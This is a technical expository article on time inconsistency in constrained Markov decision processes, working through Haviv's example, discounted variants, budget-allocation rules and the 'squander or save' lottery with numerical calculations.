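# Time inconsistency of policies optimized under discounted cost budgets

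## Cost budgets, discounting and what it means for a plan to be consistent

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step under uncertainty, earns reward, and must keep a separately counted cost within a limit on average. Researchers in robotics, telecommunications and finance use such models when a single score can't capture every requirement, such as when a machine should do its job well and also stay within a limit on energy, time or risk. The best permitted plan at the start may no longer be the best, or even permitted, when the agent solves the same problem again from a later state. This is called time inconsistency, and it can arise even when the agent's model of the world is correct and its goals have not changed. An agent that keeps re-planning may therefore exceed the limit, or abandon a plan that respected it.

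### The problem and its budget

The model consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Taking action a in state s brings a reward r(s, a) and incurs a cost c(s, a). A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy may choose at random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state, not on time or history. A reward or cost t steps in the future has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 10 five steps ahead counts as about 5.9 today, and a cost of 1 at every step forever, starting now, adds up to 10.

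Write R(π, s) for the expected discounted reward of policy π from state s, and C(π, s) for its expected discounted cost:

R(π, s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

C(π, s) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The agent starts in state s₀ with a cost budget d, and its problem is:

maximize R(π, s₀) over all policies π, subject to C(π, s₀) ≤ d.

*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses essentially this definition, but allows a random starting state and several constraints. It writes each constraint as a lower bound on a useful quantity, which becomes an upper bound on cost when the signs are reversed. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), describes the idea more plainly as having several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict what policies may do.

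The budget limits the expected cost, so a single run may cost far more than d if enough other runs cost less. It applies only from s₀, with no separate limit for later states. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* established that stationary policies are optimal for discounted constrained MDPs, though the best one depends on where the agent starts.

### Bellman's principle, and the step that a budget blocks

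Without the cost limit, the best plan survives re-planning. Bellman's principle of optimality is the property that the remainder of an optimal policy is optimal from every state the policy reaches. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, describe it as an idea that has become almost an axiom of the field, and state it as an equation. With discounting added, the equation reads

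V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] },

where V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from s and s′ is the random next state.

Suppose π is optimal from s₀, and the agent reaches some state y after t steps with probability p > 0. Suppose also that another policy, π′, would earn g > 0 more than π from y onward. Then the agent could follow π but switch to π′ if it is in y at step t. This would raise its expected reward from the start by γᵗ · p · g, which is positive, so π could not have been optimal.

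Under constant-rate discounting, the agent ranks the continuations from y in the same order at y as at s₀, because the two valuations differ only by the factor γᵗ. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved for a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time that no other way of discounting by distance in time has this property. The condition p > 0 matters because an optimal policy may prescribe a bad action in a state that it reaches with probability zero, where the mistake does not change the expected return. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* uses such a case as a counterexample to a careless reading of the principle. In finite-horizon models, dynamic programming avoids the problem by solving the equation backward from the last step and finding a best action for every state, including those the agent will never reach.

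The same argument can fail when there is a budget. Switching to π′ at y still adds γᵗ · p · g to the expected reward, but if π′ costs h more than π from y onward, the switch also adds γᵗ · p · h to the expected cost from the start. If π already uses the whole budget, the combined plan exceeds it, so its higher reward no longer contradicts the choice of π. So π can be the best permitted plan from s₀ even though π′ would earn more from y and might cost less than d when counted from y alone.

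Under a single limit on average cost, a planner can no longer improve one branch of the future independently of the others, because low costs in one branch leave room for high costs in another. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) explains this failure in the same way for resource limits. The state carries no information about the resources, so the agent cannot choose the best actions for different states independently. According to the paper, adding that information to the state recovers an ordinary MDP, but the state space then grows exponentially with the number of resources.

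When the agent reaches y, it knows that the other branches did not happen, but their costs still count in the original average. This conflicts with the requirement, which Chong and colleagues take from Shapiro's work on risk-averse optimization, that a decision should not depend on scenarios the decision-maker already knows cannot occur.

An unconstrained MDP always has a policy that is optimal from all states at once, but a constrained MDP in general does not, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) points out. Tercan and Ozay conclude that one has to solve the problem again whenever the starting distribution changes. The lack of such a policy does not by itself make a plan time-inconsistent, since a policy might be wrong only for states it never visits. A plan is inconsistent only if it fails at a state that it leads to.

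### What counts as a time-consistent problem

In *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, Osogami and Morimura (2012) give a precise definition of time-consistency for a family of problems, one for each time n and each state s the decision-maker might then be in. A state here includes the full history, so two routes to the same place count as two states. Each problem has an objective and a constraint, which the decision-maker evaluates with the information available at that time. The family is time-consistent if, at every step, any policy that is optimal for the problem at time n − 1 in state s is also optimal for the problem at time n in every state s′ that it reaches from s with positive probability. A plan that is optimal at the start therefore stays optimal through to the end. It need only be among the best plans at each step, so ties are allowed.

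Other authors apply the term to the policy. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage, the rest of it is optimal given the history so far. Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022) use a stronger definition in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, where the rest of the policy must be optimal for every possible value of the later problem's parameters, including values the policy would never produce. These definitions all differ from time consistency of a risk measure, which concerns how a numerical assessment of risk changes as information arrives.

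Under Osogami and Morimura's definition, an agent that re-plans at state y can face two problems. The old plan may no longer be permitted, because its expected cost from y exceeds the limit that applies there. The agent must then switch to a policy with a lower expected cost, and may find that no permitted policy exists. Alternatively, the old plan may still be permitted but no longer be the best, because the limit at y allows another policy that earns more reward. The agent then has a reason to incur more cost at y than the original plan provided for, which can raise the expected cost from s₀ above d.

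Osogami and Morimura trace the difficulty to the constraint. For a problem to be time-consistent whatever its objective, any policy that satisfies the constraint today must be certain to satisfy it tomorrow. A sample-path constraint, which must hold on every possible run, meets this condition. A limit on expected cost generally does not, because today's expected cost is an average over possible outcomes, and after some of them tomorrow's expected cost may exceed the limit. They conclude that constrained MDPs are not time-consistent in general, although some are.

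Their definition takes the later problems as given. This is harmless for an ordinary MDP, where "the same problem from y" has only one meaning. But a constrained MDP also needs a cost limit at y, and whether the plan is consistent depends on which limit is chosen.

### Three budgets for a re-planner

The candidates come out of one identity. Take the discounted cost c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … and pull γ out of everything after the first term, which gives c₀ + γ(c₁ + γc₂ + …). The bracket is the discounted cost as counted from the next step. Taking expectations, and supposing for simplicity that the first action is not random, one gets

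C(π, s₀) = c₀ + γ · E[C(π, s₁)].

In words, cost now plus γ times expected later cost equals total cost. The original constraint C(π, s₀) ≤ d therefore amounts to

E[C(π, s₁)] ≤ (d − c₀)/γ.

The right-hand side is what remains of the budget, restated in the units of the next step. A re-planner in s₁ may use any of these limits:

- The fresh budget is d, the full original amount, whatever the agent has spent so far.
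- The carried-over budget is (d − c₀)/γ, the same for every state that may follow.
- The allocated budget is C(π, s₁), the expected cost that the original plan π assigns to the particular state s₁.

In fresh-budget re-planning, the agent literally solves the same problem again, with the full budget d and ignoring costs already incurred. If costs are never negative, each new plan permits the agent to incur an expected cost of up to d immediately, so the only general ceiling on the expected discounted total is d + γd + γ²d + …, or d/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is ten times the budget. The total may stay well below this ceiling in a particular problem, but the re-planning procedure does not ensure that it will.

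A carried-over budget accounts for what the agent has already spent. With d = 10 and γ = 0.9, an agent that spends 3 has (10 − 3)/0.9 ≈ 7.8 left in the next step's units. If it spends nothing, it has about 11.1, more than it began with, because the same nominal cost weighs less when it comes later. The carried-over budget equals the fresh budget of 10 only if the agent spends exactly (1 − γ)d, which is 1 here.

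This rule is in one respect stricter than the original problem. Suppose again that costs are never negative and that the agent finds a permitted plan at every step. Then its remaining budget never falls below zero, so its discounted spending stays within d on every run, whereas the original constraint required this only on average. The original plan often fails this stricter requirement. If π uses up its budget, the identity implies that its later costs average exactly (d − c₀)/γ over the possible next states. Unless these costs are all equal, they exceed that figure in some states, where the old plan is now forbidden, and fall below it in others, where the agent has budget left over and may prefer another plan. The carried-over budget matches what the plan needs only when the later costs are the same in every possible next state, for example because there is only one.

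Allocated budgets deal with the other branches as well as the past, and with them Bellman's principle returns. Suppose some π′ cost no more than C(π, y) from y and earned more reward than π. The agent could then switch to π′ at y without raising the expected cost from the start, and π would not have been the best permitted plan. So π is optimal at y for the problem whose limit is C(π, y). Chong and colleagues proved a result of this kind for long-run average reward and cost. Their limit for y is whatever remains of the original constraint after one subtracts the expected cost of the other branches, divided by the probability of reaching y. In the discounted setting, one step ahead, it becomes

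[(d − c₀)/γ − Σ P(z) · C(π, z)] / P(y), summed over the next states z other than y,

where P(z) and P(y) are the probabilities of those states under the plan. If π uses its whole budget, this equals C(π, y).

Chong and colleagues concede that the result is not entirely satisfying, since one could argue that a constraint should not change with what happened in the past. The allocated budget also depends on branches that the agent knows it did not take, so Shapiro's objection still applies. However, allocating the budget does provide a workable method of computation. Carpentier and colleagues add the current constraint level to the state and let the agent change it from step to step, provided that the changes average to zero over the branches. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* likewise adds an artificial budget to the state and makes the choice of future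 budgets part of the agent's action.

### Commit, re-plan, or expect to re-plan

Strotz's consumer already faced a carried-over budget. When he reconsiders his plan, he has the original stock minus what he has consumed, undiscounted. His inconsistency came from not discounting the future at a constant rate. In a constrained MDP, the inconsistency comes from the limit on expected cost, but the possible responses are the same.

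An agent can commit, following the policy it computed at the start (the committed plan) whatever a later calculation would recommend. It can re-plan naively, solving the problem at each step and carrying out only the current action, without noticing that it will abandon the rest of the plan; Strotz called such a person a "spendthrift". Or it can anticipate re-planning and choose the best plan among those it will carry out. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, treat this last response as a game between the agent's present and future selves, and look for a policy from which no later self would gain by deviating. *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025) classifies the same responses by whether the decision-maker, in this case a shareholder, knows about the inconsistency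 and can commit.

The committed plan keeps the expected cost from s₀ within d by construction, provided the model is right. An agent that foresees its own re-planning can also stay within d, if some first action makes that possible, because it counts the costs it will actually incur. A naive re-planner with a fresh budget at each step has no such guarantee, since it checks the cost of a plan it will not complete. Strotz nevertheless thought commitment was only occasionally feasible, because people do not know their future tastes and opportunities and will pay to keep their options open.

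### The multiplier as a price

A common way to solve a constrained MDP is to replace the limit with a penalty on cost, so that the agent maximizes the expected discounted sum of r − λc. At λ = 2, an action that adds one unit of cost must bring at least two extra units of reward to be worthwhile. The multiplier is the value of λ at which an optimal policy of this unconstrained problem also solves the constrained one. It is zero if the budget does not restrict the agent. Several policies may be optimal at the multiplier, in which case the agent may have to randomize between a lower-cost and a higher-cost policy to meet d exactly. Altman (1998) studied this approach for total expected cost, with discounted cost as a special case. At a fixed λ there is no constraint left, so Bellman's principle applies and the agent has no reason to change course later. The multiplier, however, depends on the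 starting state and the budget. Carpentier and colleagues observe that if one keeps the old multiplier and starts from a later state, nothing ensures that the resulting policy meets the original limit, and the multiplier that would do so is usually different. An agent that re-solves the constrained problem is in effect changing λ as it goes. Under the optimality conditions in Chong and colleagues' paper, a plan must stay within its limit and may leave part of it unused only if the multiplier is zero. When the agent applies a new limit at y, the old plan may exceed it and so be forbidden, or may leave some of it unused at a positive multiplier, in which case a better plan may exist.

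## Haviv's example: a choice limited by a branch not taken

Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives the standard example of a constrained MDP whose best plan stops being best partway through. The agent makes a single decision. Chong and colleagues reproduce the example with its numbers, and later authors disagree mainly about what the agent should do.

### One decision with two answers

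From the starting state x, the process moves with probability 0.5 into chain 1 and with probability 0.5 to a state y. A chain is a group of states that the process never leaves once it has entered. Each chain contains some bad states. Over an infinitely long run from x, the expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125. In chain 1 this share is 0.2, and there is no reward. At y the agent chooses between two actions:

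- Action a leads to chain 2, where the reward is 10 per step and the share of bad states is 0.05.
- Action b leads to chain 3, where the reward is 20 per step and the share of bad states is 0.1.

Counted from x, the expected share of time in bad states is

with a: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

with b: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

Action a uses up the limit exactly, so even a small probability of b would exceed it. The only permitted plan from x is therefore to take a for certain, which earns 5 per step on average. If the agent starts from y instead, with the same limit of 0.125, the shares are 0.05 for a and 0.1 for b. Both actions are then within the limit, and b earns twice as much as a. The plan from x prescribes an action at y that the agent would reject if it had started there. The difference is due entirely to chain 1, which an agent at y can no longer enter.

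Haviv's criterion is the long-run average per step, not a discounted sum. The cost of any finite number of steps doesn't affect this average, so the agent uses up none of its budget by moving from x to y. A fresh budget and a carried-over budget would both be 0.125 at y, and both would lead the agent to b.

The example also needs chains that the process cannot leave. If the process settled into the same single chain wherever it started, a stationary policy would have the same long-run average from x as from y, so a plan that met the limit from one would meet it from the other. Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, note that work on learning in constrained MDPs commonly assumes a single chain, which is why so much of it could proceed despite Haviv's example. Under discounting, that assumption does not remove the problem,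 because early costs keep their weight however long the run lasts, and the starting state therefore matters even if the process can return to it.

### A discounted version

This version of Haviv's example, adapted to discounted rewards and costs, does not appear in any of the papers discussed here. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost budget is 1. The agent starts in x, where it has no choice, earns no reward and incurs no cost. One step later it is in z or y, each with probability 0.5. In z it incurs an unavoidable cost of 2 and earns nothing. In y, action a earns a reward of 10 at no cost, and action b earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 1. Then the run ends.

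Let q be the probability with which the agent takes b at y. Counted from x, its expected discounted cost and reward are

C = 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × q) = 0.9 + 0.45q

R = 0.9 × 0.5 × (10 + 10q) = 4.5 + 4.5q.

Reward rises with q, so the best plan uses the whole budget. Setting 0.9 + 0.45q equal to 1 gives q = 2/9. The committed plan therefore takes b with probability 2/9 and earns 5.5.

Over a thousand runs, the budget allows a total cost of 1,000. About 500 runs go to z and cost 1.8 each after discounting, which uses 900. The remaining 100 is enough to choose b, at 0.9 each time, in about 111 of the 500 runs that go to y, or two in nine.

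Suppose the agent plans again when it reaches y. Since b has a cost of exactly 1, it fits within both a fresh budget of 1 and a carried-over budget of (1 − 0)/0.9 ≈ 1.11, so the agent takes b for certain in either case. Its expected discounted cost from x rises to 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.35, which is 35% over the budget of 1.

| What the agent uses at y | Limit at y | Probability of b | Reward from x | Cost from x |
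|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committed plan | – | 2/9 | 5.5 | 1.00 |
| A fresh budget | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.35 |
| A carried-over budget | 1.11 | 1 | 9 | 1.35 |
| An allocated budget | 0.22 | 2/9 | 5.5 | 1.00 |

In the units of the next step, the original budget is 1.11, and the average cost over the two branches must stay within it. State z contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 to that average, leaving 0.11. Because the agent reaches y only half the time, the expected cost there can be at most 2/9, or about 0.22. The original plan could allow the high cost in z only because it kept costs in y low. The re-planner at y applies the whole 1.11 to y, including the part already used for z, so it adds 0.5 to the average when only 0.11 remains.

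Allocated budgets prevent this. They are 2/9 at y and 2 at z, and their discounted expected value is 0.9 × (0.5 × 2/9 + 0.5 × 2) = 1. Both the tighter limit at y and the looser limit at z are needed. An agent re-planning at z cannot avoid a cost of 2, so it has no permitted plan under either of the other budgets, and the carried-over budget's guarantee for single runs therefore fails.

Foresight would not help this agent, because it has no choice to make at x. Even if it knows at x that it will take b at y, it can only predict that it will overspend. To avoid this, it needs a way to bind its choice at y or a different rule for the budget it will apply there.

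The conflict also depends on how likely z is. If the agent reaches z with probability p instead of 0.5, always taking b costs 0.9 × (1 + p) from x. For p up to 1/9, this is within the budget, so the original plan always takes b and re-planning at y changes nothing. For p above 5/9, the cost of z alone exceeds the budget, so no plan from x satisfies it. Between these values, the best plan from x takes b less often than a plan made at y would.

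### The limit under which the old plan is still best

Chong and colleagues do not accept that Haviv's example refutes Bellman's principle. Haviv cited Denardo's textbook version, which requires the decisions remaining after the first transition to be optimal for the resulting state. Chong and colleagues ask whether those decisions must be optimal for the same problem. They also cite Denardo's warning that the name "principle of optimality" is misleading, because it suggests a fundamental truth when the property follows from more basic facts. For a constrained MDP, they look for those facts in the conditions that make a plan optimal.

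Their first theorem gives sufficient conditions for a plan to be optimal from x. In addition to the rules for the limit and the multiplier already described, the multiplier must not be negative, and Bellman's equation, with costs weighted by this multiplier, must hold along every path the plan can produce. The plan must also always pick an action that attains the maximum in that equation.

The second theorem extends the equation, with the same multiplier, to any later state y that the plan reaches with positive probability. If the equation failed at y, it would fail on a set of paths with positive probability, which the conditions rule out. The plan may still not be optimal at y, because it may exceed the limit that applies there.

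The third theorem therefore changes the limit. A long-run average from x is the average of the long-run averages from the states the process may be in at some later time, weighted by their probabilities. In Haviv's example, any plan within the limit from x must satisfy

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (share of bad states from y) ≤ 0.125,

so the share from y can be at most (0.125 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.05. Under this limit only a is permitted at y, and the old plan is optimal again. The same calculation for chain 1 gives a limit of 0.2, which is just what that chain requires. Chong and colleagues describe the reduction from 0.125 to 0.05 as an amount of 0.075 that the agent has "spent" in going from x to y. The word suits the arithmetic better than the story, since an agent at y has not visited a single bad state. The 0.075 is room that the plan gave to the other branch.

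Strictly, the theorem does not cover the example that motivated it. Chong and colleagues use a form of Bellman's equation for long-run averages with a single constant, which must equal the average reward, adjusted for cost by a multiplier μ, in every chain where the plan may end. This adjusted average is −0.075μ in chain 1 and 10 + 0.075μ in chain 2. The two are equal only if μ is about −67, but the conditions require μ to be at least zero. The theorem's formula for the value at y gives the same μ, because it sets the average reward from y, 10, equal to the average reward from x, 5, minus 0.075μ.

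The limit of 0.05 still holds, because it follows from the averaging alone. A policy keeps within 0.125 from x exactly when it keeps within 0.05 from y, so both problems permit the same choices. A suitable penalty also exists, since a is better than b at y if the penalty is more than 200 units of reward per unit of bad-state share. An equation with a separate constant for each chain would accommodate this case.

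### Keeping the old price instead of the old budget

An agent might therefore be able to carry forward a price instead of a budget. This works in Haviv's example. At a price of 250, for instance, action a is worth 10 − 250 × 0.05 = −2.5 at y, and b is worth 20 − 250 × 0.1 = −5. The agent prefers a whether it evaluates the choice at x or at y, and it doesn't need to know about chain 1.

In the discounted version, the multiplier from the original problem does not determine the choice at y. With a multiplier of 10, a is worth 10 at y and b is worth 20 − 10 × 1 = 10. An agent that has kept only the multiplier therefore has no reason to prefer either action or any mixture of them, and its expected cost from x can be anywhere between 0.90 and 1.35, depending on how it breaks the tie.

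Changing the price slightly does not solve this. Just below 10, the agent takes b for certain and overspends. Just above 10, it takes a for certain, which leaves a tenth of the budget unused and lowers its reward from 5.5 to 4.5. No price makes the mixture of 2/9 better than both pure actions, because at any price the mixture's value lies between theirs. The agent must therefore remember the mixing probability along with the price, or remember the allocated budget and recompute the probability at y.

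How much the agent has to remember in this way depends on the number of constraints. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) describes an algorithm that computes optimal policies whose amount of randomization along any run is bounded by the number of constraints. The example has one constraint and one state where the agent must randomize.

If an agent solves the constrained problem again at y with a carried-over budget of 1.11, it cannot use up that budget even by taking b. The budget therefore no longer restricts it, and the multiplier falls from 10 to zero. The agent then ignores cost at y, although that cost still counts toward the average from x.

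### Whether the limit should count what the agent cannot change

Haviv draws the opposite conclusion from his example. According to Chong and colleagues, he holds that b is the sensible choice at y and that a constraint ruling it out has the wrong form. He proposes a sample-path constraint on the long-run share of bad states, so that a low share on one branch cannot offset a high share on another. Ross and Varadarajan (1991), in *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint*, had already studied maximizing expected reward under such a constraint.

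But Haviv's proposal rules out every policy from x in his own example. With probability 0.5 the process enters chain 1, where, whatever the agent does, the share of bad states is 0.2, above the sample-path limit of 0.125. Haviv notes this himself but, according to Chong and colleagues, offers no way around it. The problem becomes time-consistent under Osogami and Morimura's definition, but only because there is no optimal plan at x that could later stop being optimal.

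Raising the sample-path limit does not achieve the original purpose either. The lowest limit that any policy can satisfy is 0.2, which permits b. The expected share of bad states from x is then 0.15, more than the old constraint allowed. In the discounted version, a limit on every run would have to be at least 1.8 for any plan to satisfy it, and it would also let the agent take b every time.

Chong and colleagues propose a compromise. They observe that in a class of models that includes Haviv's, the sample-path constraint can be replaced with a separate limit on the expected value for each chain. Each limit counts only what happens in its own chain. Chain 3's bad-state share of 0.1 is below 0.125, so entering chain 3 is permitted no matter how likely the process is to end up there. No policy can satisfy the limit for chain 1, but they would omit that limit because an agent at y has no control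 over whether the process enters chain 1. With limits on only chains 2 and 3, b is permitted and optimal from both x and y. In general, they recommend constraining only the consequences of decisions.

This removes the inconsistency by giving up the original limit. The agent takes b, just as a naive re-planner with a limit of 0.125 at y would, and the expected share of bad states from x is 0.15. But the designer has chosen this outcome deliberately and no longer claims that the total from x stays within 0.125.

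Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. Suppose it caps the failure rate of a large fleet of machines, and half the machines fail often for reasons their controller cannot influence. The public bears all of these failures, so the other machines must be run more cautiously to keep the fleet under the cap. Then a is correct at y, and the branch not taken is relevant because other machines did take it. If the limit instead sets a standard of care for a single decision-maker, it seems unreasonable to hold an agent at y to a stricter standard because of an event that was never under its control and did not happen. Haviv's numbers fit either reading, so calculation alone cannot settle the dispute.

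The rule about control is also harder to apply when the agent has only partial influence. Chong and colleagues say that their diagnosis would hold even if the agent could affect the probability of entering chain 1 by its action at x. Suppose that an action at x lowers this probability from 0.5 to 0.1, but no action can lower it to zero. If the designer keeps the separate limit on chain 1, every policy still violates it, because the share of bad states within that chain remains 0.2. If the designer leaves it out, the constraint gives the agent no reason to take the action. A limit on the expected total would give the agent a reason, because the action would allow it to take b at y. With only a 0.1 chance of chain 1, taking b leads to an expected share of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.11, which is below the limit of 0.125.

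### Reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states

Misra and colleagues adapt Haviv's example to a problem in which an agent must reach a target while keeping the probability of entering an unsafe state below a limit. The process stops when the agent reaches the target or an unsafe state. Haviv's 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1 become probabilities of ending in an unsafe state, and his rewards become costs that the agent wants to minimize, 20 for a and 10 for b. The agent still has to choose a from x and would choose b from y.

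This version is closer to the discounted setting than Haviv's, because the agent adds up costs until a random stopping time. An expected discounted sum equals an expected undiscounted sum over a process that continues after each step with probability γ.

Misra and colleagues reject the changed limits of Chong and colleagues because they think a safety guarantee should not depend on previous outcomes. They also do not use the approach from Chow and Pavone's *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015), because it requires the agent to compute the set of permitted policies at every step. Their method gives each state its own multiplier and the same limit of 0.125. They treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions to minimize cost plus penalties, and an opponent chooses the multipliers to maximize that sum.

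At y, the agent's total is 20 + λ(0.05 − 0.125) if it takes a and 10 + λ(0.10 − 0.125) if it takes b. Both brackets are negative, so a positive λ would only lower the total. The opponent therefore sets λ to zero, and the agent takes b at a cost of 10. Misra and colleagues then use this result in the calculation at x, find that b is optimal there too, and conclude that Bellman's principle holds. They consider this intuitively right, since an agent at y cannot enter chain 1.

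The calculation at x, however, counts only the risk from chain 1, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and compares that with the limit of 0.125. It leaves out the risk after the agent reaches y. According to the paper's earlier calculation, the total probability of an unsafe state from x is 0.15 if the agent takes b. In the game as Misra and colleagues first define it, an opponent at x could then raise the penalty without bound, and the agent would have to return to a. The method therefore yields a policy that is the same whichever state it is computed from, but that exceeds the limit the original problem set at x. An engineer who needs the probability of failure from the start to stay below 0.125 cannot use it.

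Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) look for a single deterministic policy that maximizes one reward in all states at once, subject to a probabilistic constraint on another. They consider this requirement natural for safety-critical robots but hard to meet, and warn that it can make learning unstable. If the limit in Haviv's example applies separately at x and at y, no policy can meet the requirement, because it would have to take a at y to be permitted from x, and b at y to be optimal from y.

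Misra and colleagues also restrict the agent to stationary policies, which can rule out the best plan in problems of this kind. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) show this with a three-state example in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*. In the first state, the agent can wait safely or try to move on. An attempt leaves it in the first state with probability 0.9. If it does move, it enters the unsafe state with probability β and reaches the target with probability 1 − β. Suppose β = 0.2 and the probability of ever entering the unsafe state must not exceed 0.16.

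A stationary policy that tries with any positive probability will eventually leave the first state, and it then enters the unsafe state with probability 0.2. This exceeds the limit, so the only permitted stationary policy is to wait forever, which never reaches the target. But the agent can choose at random once, at the start, between trying until it gets out (with probability 0.8) and waiting forever (with probability 0.2). It then enters the unsafe state with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is just within the limit, and reaches the target with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. As β approaches zero, with the limit set in the same way, the advantage over stationary policies approaches one.

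Discounting would remove this obstacle. An agent that tries less often postpones the danger, and later costs weigh less in a discounted sum, so a stationary policy can lower its discounted cost to any level by trying rarely enough. Omidi and colleagues count an unsafe outcome in full whenever it happens, so postponing it does not make it count for less.

Their general method combines two stationary policies. The agent starts with one, switches to the other at a random time, and records whether it has switched. In an example with six states, the agent must stay safe with probability at least 0.85. One policy reaches the target with probability 0.59 but stays safe with probability only 0.81, while the other stays safe with probability 0.96 but reaches the target with probability only 0.38. The combined policy reaches the target with probability 0.54 and stays safe with probability exactly 0.85.

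The marker is necessary because the agent must not draw the lot again. In the three-state example, an agent that replans at each step and draws the instruction to wait would still be in the first state at the next step, with the same limit of 0.16. It would arrive at the same lottery and draw again. Eventually it would try to get out, so its probability of entering the unsafe state would rise from 0.16 to 0.2, even though every plan it made was within the limit.

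## The lottery example: large budgets for unlikely states

In Haviv's example, the limit under which the old plan stays optimal is tighter than the original one. In other cases the limit can be looser, and for a state the agent is unlikely to reach, it can be so loose that it restricts nothing. Chong and colleagues show this with an example they call "squander or save", which they present as a difficulty for their own theorem.

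### One lottery, four plans

A person enters a lottery and wins with small probability ε. A winner can squander the money or save it, and a loser can buy a yacht or do without. Spending brings more enjoyment but leaves the person broke more often before retirement. The expected share of time spent broke must not exceed 0.3.

In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone turn this into a two-step problem without discounting. The player wins the lottery with probability 0.1 and makes no decision until after the draw, when both winners and losers choose whether to squander or save. A winner who squanders gets a satisfaction of 50 and is certain to go bankrupt, while one who saves gets 30 and goes bankrupt with probability 0.05. A loser who squanders gets 20 and goes bankrupt with probability 0.4, while one who saves gets 10 and goes bankrupt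 with probability 0.2. The overall probability of bankruptcy, calculated before the draw, must be at most 0.3.

| After a win | After a loss | Probability of bankruptcy | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | Save | 0.185 | 12 |
| Squander | Save | 0.28 | 14 |
| Save | Squander | 0.365 | 21 |
| Squander | Squander | 0.46 | 23 |

Both plans in which the loser squanders break the limit. Of the other two, squandering only after a win is better. Its risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is within the limit of 0.3 even though every winner goes bankrupt. Out of 1,000 players, about 100 winners and 180 of the 900 losers go bankrupt, for a total of 280, and the limit allows 300.

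### How the limit at the winning state grows

The changed limit follows from the same averaging as in Haviv's example. Suppose that losers save. Any plan within the original limit must then satisfy

ε × (winner's risk) + (1 − ε) × 0.2 ≤ 0.3,

so the winner's risk can be at most 0.2 + 0.1/ε. Chong and colleagues express the change as an amount C to be subtracted from the original limit:

C = −(0.3 − 0.2) × (1 − ε)/ε = 0.1(1 − 1/ε).

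Each loser stays 0.1 below the limit, and there are (1 − ε)/ε losers for every winner. With ε = 0.1, nine losers leave a total of 0.9 unused, which raises the winner's limit from 0.3 to 1.2. C is negative because ε is less than 1, so subtracting it loosens the limit. In Haviv's example, C was positive (0.075) because the other branch was above the limit.

As ε shrinks, the winner's limit grows without bound, reaching 10.2 at ε = 0.01. Any limit of 1 or more permits everything, because no probability can exceed 1. The winner's limit reaches 1 when ε falls to 1/8. Chong and colleagues state that squandering is optimal for ε below 1/11. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because the limit has risen by 1 at ε = 1/11, and a rise of 0.7 is enough to permit a winner to go broke with certainty.

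They explain that a winner may squander money because winning is so unlikely that the winner's conduct hardly affects the average, not because the winner has more money to spend. They take this as evidence that a limit on the expected total is the wrong form of constraint, as Haviv had argued.

### Planning again after the draw

Suppose the winner solves the problem again with the limit of 0.3. The draw uses none of the budget and there is no discounting, so the budget is 0.3 whether it is reset or carried over. Squandering after a win has a risk of 1, which exceeds the limit, so the winner saves. The loser also saves, because squandering after a loss has a risk of 0.4.

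The agent that plans again therefore saves in both states. Its risk from the start is 0.185, well within the limit, and its expected satisfaction is 12 instead of 14. Planning again makes the agent more cautious here than the original problem required, whereas in Haviv's example it led the agent over the limit. The results differ because both branches of the lottery contain an option with a risk of at most 0.3, and if every branch stays within 0.3, so does their average. Haviv's chain 1 had no such option, and the agent at y had no reason to compensate for the excess risk in chain 1.

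A sample-path constraint would produce the same behaviour from the outset. Chong and colleagues point out that it forbids squandering even after a win. At least one plan also satisfies the constraint here, whereas none did in Haviv's own example. In a variant called "yacht or not", the winner and the loser each decide whether to buy a yacht. Under a sample-path constraint, the loser cannot buy one without exceeding the limit, but the winner can, and doing so is the winner's best choice. The constraint treats the two differently because their finances differ, whereas the limit on the average in "squander or save" treats them differently because winning is rare.

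### What randomizing would change

The result depends on more than the rarity of a win. Chow and Pavone consider only deterministic policies, and the example works differently if the agent can randomize. The following calculation does not appear in either paper.

The plan that saves in both states has a risk of 0.185, which leaves 0.115 of the limit unused. Letting the winner squander would add 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 to the risk and 0.1 × 20 = 2 to expected satisfaction, or about 21 per unit of risk. Letting the loser squander would add 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the risk and 0.9 × 10 = 9 to expected satisfaction, or 50 per unit of risk. The loser's spending is a far better use of the limit, but only the winner's spending fits within the remaining 0.115.

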